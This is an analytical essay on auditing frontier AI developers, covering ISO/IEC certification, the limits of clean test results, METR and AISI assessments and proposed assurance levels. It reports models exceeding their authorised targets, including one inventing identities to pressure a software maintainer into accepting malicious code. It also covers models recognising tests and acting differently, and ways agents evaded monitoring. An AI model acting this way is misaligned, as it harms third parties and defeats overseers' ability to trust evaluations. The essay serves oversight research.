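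An audit checks requirements defined beforehand, and ISO/IEC 42001 tells organisations to consider the intended purpose of their AI systems. This works well for hiring software, which has a clear purpose. But a single frontier model may draft tax letters, debug a bank's code and explain how viruses spread. Its developer may discover only after training that it can also break into computer networks, and nobody can write a specific requirement for an ability they don't know about.

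After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. An auditor who had checked GPT-5.6 Sol only against older tests might have found nothing wrong.

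However, ISO/IEC allows requirements to be general. The requirement "The model must stay within the limits its user sets" would have covered this behaviour, and someone could have written it before training began. Inspectors may use professional judgement to decide whether an object meets a general requirement. A laboratory can test what a model can do before anyone decides what is acceptable. A requirement can also oblige the developer to look for dangerous abilities before each release and to let outsiders repeat the search.

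General requirements make inspectors more likely to disagree. If a model trying to finish a task opens a server that its instructions did not mention, one inspector may consider this a breach and another may call it initiative. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge. The definition of audit in ISO/IEC 17000 allows an auditor who finds an unexpected danger to state a new requirement and then gather evidence about it. This amounts to a second, smaller audit and is slower than checking a fixed list.

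The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 is not a serious obstacle either, because the standard does not limit a system to one intended purpose and covers foreseeable misuse.

### Harm before there is a product

A developer may use a new model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. During that time, the model could damage the company's systems, or thieves could steal it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal deployment, security and how the company makes safety decisions.

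Even testing can go wrong. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports on the models' abilities and risks. The company said it had become less certain after incidents related to how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

A certifier who waits for a finished product would miss such events, and a law that applies only once a product is on sale would not cover them. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the object of an assessment need not be a product, so an auditor can examine how a developer uses a model that has no customers, just as a nuclear regulator can inspect a power station before it produces electricity. A developer can choose whether to include internal use in the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

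The same problem exists for simpler AI. An employer that builds its own ranking software and never sells it can still turn away good applicants. Internal use is a strong reason to audit the organisation as well as its products, but it does not require a new concept of audit.

### What ten thousand clean tests show

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests will show no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

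(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

A laboratory that runs 10,000 tests without a failure cannot rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses, though the true number could be zero. If it had seen one failure, the upper bound would rise to about 47,000. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A popular chatbot could give 30,000 bad recipes without much harm, but 30,000 sets of working instructions for a weapon would be a disaster.

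The calculation also explains why a reported failure rate of 0%, like GPT-6 Astra's, is hard to interpret without the number of tests. If a model has no failures in 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a laboratory writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, but all the versions of a scenario tend to pass or fail together, the 10,000 prompts give little more information than 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3%. Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. Someone who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards can reuse and share it, so a failure that was extremely rare during testing can become common within a day.

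All of this also applies to hiring software and other ordinary products. Engineers can't fly a new airliner for hundreds of millions of hours before it carries passengers, so they also test individual parts, calculate how they might fail, add backup systems and study the records of earlier aircraft. An AI auditor can similarly examine the filters around a model and the staff who watch for abuse. A filter that caught 99% of failures would cut the 30,000 failures to 300, provided that wording that fooled the model was no more likely than other wording to fool the filter.

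Engineers understand far better how the parts of an aircraft work together than anyone understands how the numbers inside a language model produce an answer. AI auditors therefore have to rely more on sampling. The difference is one of degree, and it affects any product that uses a large neural network.

### Models that recognise tests

ISO/IEC notes that a test procedure can control variables to make the result more accurate or reliable. For a language model, being tested is itself a variable that testers find hard to control, because the model may behave differently under test, whereas a brick weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply that the model is conscious.

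Frontier models can often tell tests from real use when asked, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found in *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as whether the transcript came from a benchmark or a live service. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. These figures probably overstate how well models notice tests in practice, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise.

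In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models they studied, but warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught.

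A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six open models. In every model, at the layer where the signal was clearest, a simple detector distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with a score above 0.7, on the same scale as before. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint of awareness, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers did. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness that it does not always put into words.

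#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's recognising a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 313 harmful requests under eight conditions, ranging from no hint of a test to an open announcement of one. Models that recognised the test more often tended to answer more safely. When the researchers inserted at the start of the models' reasoning a statement that this was an evaluation, the share of safe answers rose by 33% on average, and from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B.

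The inserted statement may have worked like an instruction to be careful, so the experiment shows the effect such a thought can have but not how often it arises naturally. Even when DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had leaned towards refusal, it still gave an unsafe answer 94.4% of the time.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) identified internal patterns linked to reasoning about tests, then edited three open models to strengthen or weaken those patterns. The table shows how often each model carried out harmful tasks that named real institutions, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University.

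| Model | Unedited | Less aware of tests | More aware of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

If the edits changed only test awareness, a normal test would make Qwen3 look safer than it is. The other two models became more likely to do harm when they were more aware of tests, perhaps because they treated tasks in a test as having no real consequences. An auditor therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount from every safety score. But the edits may have affected more than test awareness, since Qwen3 carried out more harmful tasks after either edit.

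Other results are mixed. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 recognising a test and adjusting its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. How much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

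An auditor who removes signs of evaluation awareness from a model's reasoning does not necessarily stop the model from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, a harmless feature of Python code, more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still used type hints 7.0% more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

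#### How auditors could respond

One response is to make tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and gave models ordinary tasks based on how their own staff used it. When they showed three Claude models a real transcript and a simulated one, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognise. Some dangerous situations hardly ever occur in real use, so their appearance is evidence of a test.

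If a model also encountered such tasks in real use, it would probably be suspicious there too, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior. This reasoning applies to common tasks, but an auditor most wants to know what a model does on the rare occasion when it has a real opportunity to do serious damage.

Defenders of existing audits can also point out that the problem of behaving differently during a test is older than AI. Learner drivers know when an examiner is in the car, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI auditor can similarly compare test results with records of real use, if the developer has the records and privacy rules permit it.

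People at Volkswagen wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so an investigator could find them, their messages and the code. A language model, however, can learn to respond differently to tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. Auditors usually look for deception through interviews and company records, which would not reveal this behavior.

The remaining option is to examine the inside of the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had trained the behaviour into the model, but an auditor of a commercial model would lack that knowledge.

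This argument comes closest to showing a difference of kind, because more tests of the same sort would not solve the problem. If a model would behave differently outside the tests, passing many of them is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Better methods of reading a model's internal activity could reduce this to a difference of degree, but current methods are too unreliable to settle whether a model is safe.

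The argument applies if the hiring firm rents a frontier model to rank applications, but not if it uses a simple ranking model that only turns applications into scores. A frontier model may treat test applications with obviously invented names differently from real ones.

### A new model every few weeks

A certification body normally visits the holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate once a year. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came later. An auditor who visited in May 2026 and returned a year later would find that the company had released several models between the visits.

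Even a short period of extra training can affect how far auditors can trust a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two open models that differ only in that the newer one had about three more weeks of one training stage. The newer model mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. Auditors who had shown that their tests worked well on the older model would need to check this again on the newer one.

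However, the yearly visit comes from the rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 17000 sets no interval for surveillance. A scheme for frontier models could require a new assessment for each model, or whenever the developer removes a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

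The hiring firm also updates its system more often than its auditor's yearly visit, but the auditor can repeat a fixed test of shortlist rates in an afternoon. Auditing a frontier model takes longer. If an audit starts on the day of release and takes eight weeks, and the developer releases a replacement after ten weeks, the report describes the latest model for only two weeks. Developers could help by giving auditors earlier access, and auditors could help by automating more of the work, without changing what an audit is.

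### Evidence that only the developer has

An auditor has to obtain relevant information about the object being audited, and the developer of a frontier model holds most of it. The developer has the unreleased versions, the training records and the results of failed tests, and it employs many of the people who can interpret them. Without that access, an outsider may not know which experiment to ask about.

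Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to learn less from public products over time. Developers may withhold details of risks and safeguards to avoid helping criminals. Systems in which several models work together will also reveal less about how they reached an answer. A central question in proposals such as the AI Assurance Levels is therefore how much access an auditor needs.

Auditors in other fields already work with confidential information. Banks show auditors their accounts, and companies let security testers attack their networks under contract. Other AI systems can also be hard to audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes opaque models, poor documentation and a lack of standard audit tools as problems for AI in general. A small firm with no record of where its training data came from may be harder to audit than a large developer with good records.

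Accountants have largely agreed on how to value a loan or record a debt, so an outside auditor can check a bank's figures by methods the bank did not invent. A frontier AI developer and its auditor are often both still working out how to measure a danger, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers themselves have limited ability to understand the risks of their systems. Even an auditor with full access would therefore be relying on immature science. This difference from bank auditing is one of degree, because better research and more trained auditors would reduce it, but a contract cannot provide either quickly.

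### How far the existing definitions can go

Someone who doubts that frontier models need a different kind of audit could build a demanding one entirely from ISO/IEC 17000. Suppose a developer claims that since January it has put no model into use, inside or outside the company, without first testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Auditors can verify this claim because it concerns past events. They could compare the list of tests with computing records to look for omitted models, and interview the engineers who ran the tests.

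Specialists in biological weapons could then use their professional judgement to inspect the tests against a general requirement that the tests be able to detect serious danger. The scheme could require surveillance whenever the developer trained a new model, and the certification body could suspend its statement if the developer skipped a test.

Audits in aviation, nuclear power and finance strengthen this case. Airlines change their fleets and procedures, banks change their investments every day, and nuclear operators keep security plans secret. Because inspectors cannot safely cause a meltdown to test a reactor's safety systems, they examine the design, the equipment, staff training and the response to small faults. If society can audit organisations whose worst failures are too dangerous to test, a frontier developer's complexity and secrecy alone do not justify a new audit vocabulary.

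This reply works for claims about what the developer did, but it is weaker for claims about what the model will do, such as "this model will not sabotage its users' work". A nuclear inspector can rely on well-tested physics and decades of operating experience, and a pump runs the same whether or not it is being inspected. For a frontier model, the evidence comes largely from tests that the model may recognise and from internal measurements that researchers are still learning to interpret.

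Brundage and colleagues point out that strict oversight in other industries often began only after major disasters. Inspectors also learned from those disasters what to look for. Auditors of frontier models have few accidents to learn from and good reason not to wait for more, so they need to be more cautious about what they conclude when an audit finds no problems.

When an auditor cannot tell whether the requirements are met, the decision under ISO/IEC 17000 is that fulfilment has not been demonstrated. Heidari and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. ISO/IEC 17000 does not prevent a developer from releasing a model after such an outcome. Only a law, a contract or the developer's own policy could do that.

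## How frontier developers are assessed now, and what is proposed

Frontier developers face two kinds of outside assessment in 2026. Certification bodies audit their management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, a process that ends in an attestation. Specialist evaluators and government institutes examine their models and their claims about risk, but do not issue an attestation.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

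Anthropic calls itself one of the first frontier developers to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by ANAB, issued it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public registry entry, also shows the certification. In January 2026, the Japanese agency IPA named Google, another frontier developer, among companies with the certification.

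The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to find out. Anthropic lists the certificate on a page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies build on its models, and directs users of consumer plans to a separate page. This list of products does not establish the scope stated on the certificate, but readers can request the company's compliance documents through an online portal.

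The reader should check whether the scope of a frontier developer's audit includes training new models and using them internally. If it covered only the supply of commercial products, the auditors could have done their job properly without looking at a model that the developer's staff were already using.

Anthropic hopes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities and oversees its AI work. But it does not attest that any particular model poses low risk, and outsiders have had to examine that claim separately.

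### METR's October review of a claim about misalignment

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them. By its own account, METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July, including one that only its staff could use. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. It supported the rating with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has missed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that its models recognise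 tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

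Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

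METR's reason for agreeing, the model's limited capability, matters more than the agreement itself. If the reviewers had found that the safeguards worked, a reader could have expected some of that assurance to carry over to the next model. Limited capability gives no such assurance, because Anthropic is trying to make the next model more capable.

An earlier review distinguished even more sharply between whether a claim was true and whether the evidence given for it was sound. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research, assessing the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and ways to reduce the risk. It objected that the argument relied on a small staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because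 of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out the objections in full, and METR issued an updated version to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make.

A certification body that reached that combination of findings could not have issued a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17000, it decides based on whether the client has demonstrated that it fulfils the requirements, so a claim that is probably true but poorly supported fails.

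### METR's November assessment of research acceleration

In the August report, Anthropic also told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and described a speed-up of more than two as plausible.

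The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more computing power or other inputs, caused the increase.

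Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly 140 working days of staff time, compared with 9.5 for the audit of the hiring firm's whole management system in the earlier example.

The evaluators held about 15 interviews and saw internal figures on training, staff numbers and AI use, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not request or receive access to those models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

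Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the company's composite benchmark rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

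An auditor would need a decision rule to turn these numbers into a finding. Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could not show that its speed-up was below two if it had the burden of proof, nor could a critic with that burden show that it was above two. The comparison is also inexact, because METR measured against the average rate over a period, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If progress within that period was uneven, the relevant ratio could be below 1.9.

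METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

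Readers cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell where evidence is missing.

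The gaps make it hard to settle an argument about the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, including work by AI, and C is computing power for experiments. If AI doubles L while C stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles C, progress doubles. In this hypothetical example, faster labour alone would explain 46% of the increase, and Tadepalli puts AI's real share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute is separate from computing power for experiments.

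METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

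Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI tests of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 in which the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI had switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to find out what the model could do, and had left internet access on, which was its standard practice. In one case, the model invented identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains software on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, to accept malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

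Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. That figure applies to one task, without safeguards, and does not estimate how often the model misbehaves for customers. The result is useful because AISI observed the behaviour directly, whereas METR's October reviewers had only Anthropic's account of its models.

Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning training runs when the exercise began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. The company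 says it has also fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the repairs. In a certification audit, the auditors would have to check such a repair themselves if they had graded the weakness as a major nonconformity.

METR also ran a pilot that assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. Assessing companies in a common exercise makes them easier to compare than reviewing each on separate terms.

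### What the vocabulary makes of these cases

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR has not intended to claim that it audited anything. The definitions in ISO/IEC 17000 mostly support not making that claim.

| Case | Object | Activity | Attestation | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management system | Audit | Yes, certification | Third |
| METR's October review | Claim that misalignment risk was low | Closest to validation | No | Third |
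| METR's estimate of acceleration | Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models | Measurement without a fixed requirement | No | Third |
| METR's companion review | Claims about automated research | Verification and validation | No | Third |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Monitoring system | Testing | No | Third |
| AISI's cyber tests | Model without its usual safeguards | Testing | No | Probably second |

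The October review resembles validation because a rating of catastrophic risk is a prediction. The claim "AI has not yet doubled our speed" describes the present, so METR could in principle verify it. The estimate of acceleration would become part of an audit if someone stated a requirement beforehand, such as that Anthropic must report crossing its own threshold within 30 days. METR could then compare the date of the crossing with the date of the report.

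ISO/IEC 17000 lists regulators among second parties because they represent users. AISI is not a regulator in the usual sense, since it cannot forbid a release, but it tests models on behalf of a public that uses them, so "second party" fits it better than "third party". The label is not a criticism, because a government that wants to know whether a model endangers its citizens has less reason to flatter the developer than a firm that hopes to be hired again.

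METR is a third party as long as it controls its own methods and conclusions. Anthropic's veto in October and redactions in November gave the company power over publication, but not over METR's findings. On a strict reading, an evaluator might not be free from the developer's control if the developer can suppress its report.

### What auditors can see

How much an outsider can establish depends on access, which has ranged widely in 2026.

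| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does it refuse a dangerous request? | What could it do without safeguards? |
| The model without safeguards | Can it break into a network? | How does the developer use it internally? |
| An internal risk report | Does the developer's argument hold together? | Does the report omit anything important? |
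| Records and interviews | Do the figures and the staff support the argument? | Are there records that nobody mentioned? |
| A desk, a company computer and internal tools | How do staff make safety decisions in practice? | Does anyone take care to hide things from visitors? |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the last kind of access for METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's publications. Losing the veto is a real concession, but the November assessment showed how much can still be redacted from a report even when nobody vetoes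 it.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators may not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one AI developer, but it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it gains if they trust the models. Where it uses Claude in that work, it also has a user's interest and would count as a second party.

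Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Developers and evaluators therefore negotiate access case by case, and a reader has to study the terms of each engagement to judge how far to trust its result.

Evaluators also need to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. Such precautions make it easier for a developer to share secrets, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

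### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these separate arrangements with a regular practice they call frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' safety and security claims and judges their systems and practices against relevant standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". An assessment based only on the public product would not meet this definition, but it would still be an audit under ISO/IEC 17000 if it judged the product against stated requirements.

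The audits would cover four categories of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack. The second is unintended behaviour by the AI system, whether an ordinary error or the pursuit of a wrong goal. The third is information security, which covers the theft of a model or of users' data. The fourth is emergent social phenomena, which include addiction to AI and chatbots that encourage self-harm. In each category, the auditors would check the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

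The four categories give auditors more to look for than ISO/IEC 42001 does, since the standard lets an organisation identify its own risks. If a developer had never considered whether users were becoming dependent on its chatbot, this kind of audit would still assess it on that risk.

The object of assessment is the whole organisation, which Brundage and colleagues divide into digital systems, computing hardware and governance. They argue that risk comes from how these interact. In METR's work at OpenAI, for example, testing the model alone would not have revealed that the company was failing to monitor some of its training runs, and reading the company's monitoring policy might not have either.

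For this, auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, information on how computing power is allocated, governance records and staff. How much access they need would depend on the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give. A developer could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system might summarise the material for them. The auditors would then have to trust the summary, which would be harder if the developer's own model wrote it.

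Under the proposal, findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. If METR's October review had followed this rule, its agreement that the risk was low might have applied only "while no model is more capable than those of 15 July". The finding would then have expired when a more capable model appeared, without anyone having to withdraw it.

Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from stronger demand for audits. That is no reason to reject the argument, but governments should compare the proposed requirements with advice from people who would not be selling audits.

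### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit report know how thorough the audit was.

| Level | Reliance on the developer | What the auditors can speak about | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of practice in January 2026; a baseline for all frontier AI |
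| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception | As for AAL-3 | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer states that it trained only five large models this year and tested each one for dangerous abilities. At AAL-1, auditors might test one of the models and read the developer's reports on the rest. At AAL-2, they might compare the list of five with the company's computing records and question the engineers. At AAL-3, they could seek evidence outside the developer's control, such as electricity readings from its data centres. At AAL-4, they would have to be able to rule out a sixth model trained on rented chips under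 another name.

A higher level gives more confidence in the findings, good or bad. Auditors might find excellent safety practices at one developer in an AAL-1 audit and serious failings at a rival in an AAL-2 audit. A developer that advertised "AAL-2" as a safety grade would mislead its customers, much as a company does when it presents a management system certificate as a certificate for its product.

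METR's November assessment doesn't fit neatly into one level. It assessed Anthropic as a company, with access well beyond what an AAL-1 audit needs. But METR still depended heavily on Anthropic, which supplied almost all the data and could refuse requests. Assigning a single level would hide the fact that an assessment can reach AAL-2 in its access but fall short in other respects.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. On the technical side, an auditor who wants to rule out deception must show that no records are missing, that the tested model is the one in use, and that no training took place elsewhere. Auditors lack reliable ways to prove from the outside what a large set of chips has computed. Models that recognise tests can also behave differently during them, so even an honest developer can pass on a false impression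 of its model.

One organisational obstacle is finding enough skilled people. METR needed about 140 working days to examine one question at one company, and few people can do such work. The other is trust, because a developer would have to let outsiders see nearly everything, including secrets worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a research programme and early pilots at the leading companies to find out how far these obstacles can be reduced.

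Auditors can catch many deceptions long before they can rule out all of them. For example, they can compare a developer's computing bills with its list of models using existing methods.

### Three ways forward

Governments and developers could build on the existing system of certification, create a separate profession, or give the work to public officials.

#### Extending ISO certification and accreditation

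A scheme owner could write requirements for frontier developers and let certification bodies assess them under the standards that already govern product certification and the verification of claims. An organisation like METR could seek accreditation to validate and verify claims. Accreditation bodies would then check its competence and impartiality, customers could appeal or complain, and other countries would have a route to recognising the results. No proposed new institution would start with all of these arrangements in place. The existing system also has rules for what happens after an audit. Someone outside the audit team decides whether to issue a statement, the statement has a scope, and the body that issued it can suspend it.

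The main objection is that the system has procedures but no requirements worth applying to a frontier model. SC 42 took more than three years to write ISO/IEC 42001, and its guide to AI certification schemes is due only in late 2027. Scientists still disagree about how to measure some of the dangers, and a committee of national bodies cannot settle that disagreement by consensus. If it tried, it might choose requirements that are easy to check over those that matter. A certifier with a year's experience of AI could then issue a valid certificate that did not show whether the model was dangerous.

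#### A separate profession with its own overseer

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to be overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The AI version would be a nonprofit that writes standards, subject to final government approval, and can revoke an auditor's accreditation. A separate programme would accredit auditors at several levels, with endorsements for specialities.

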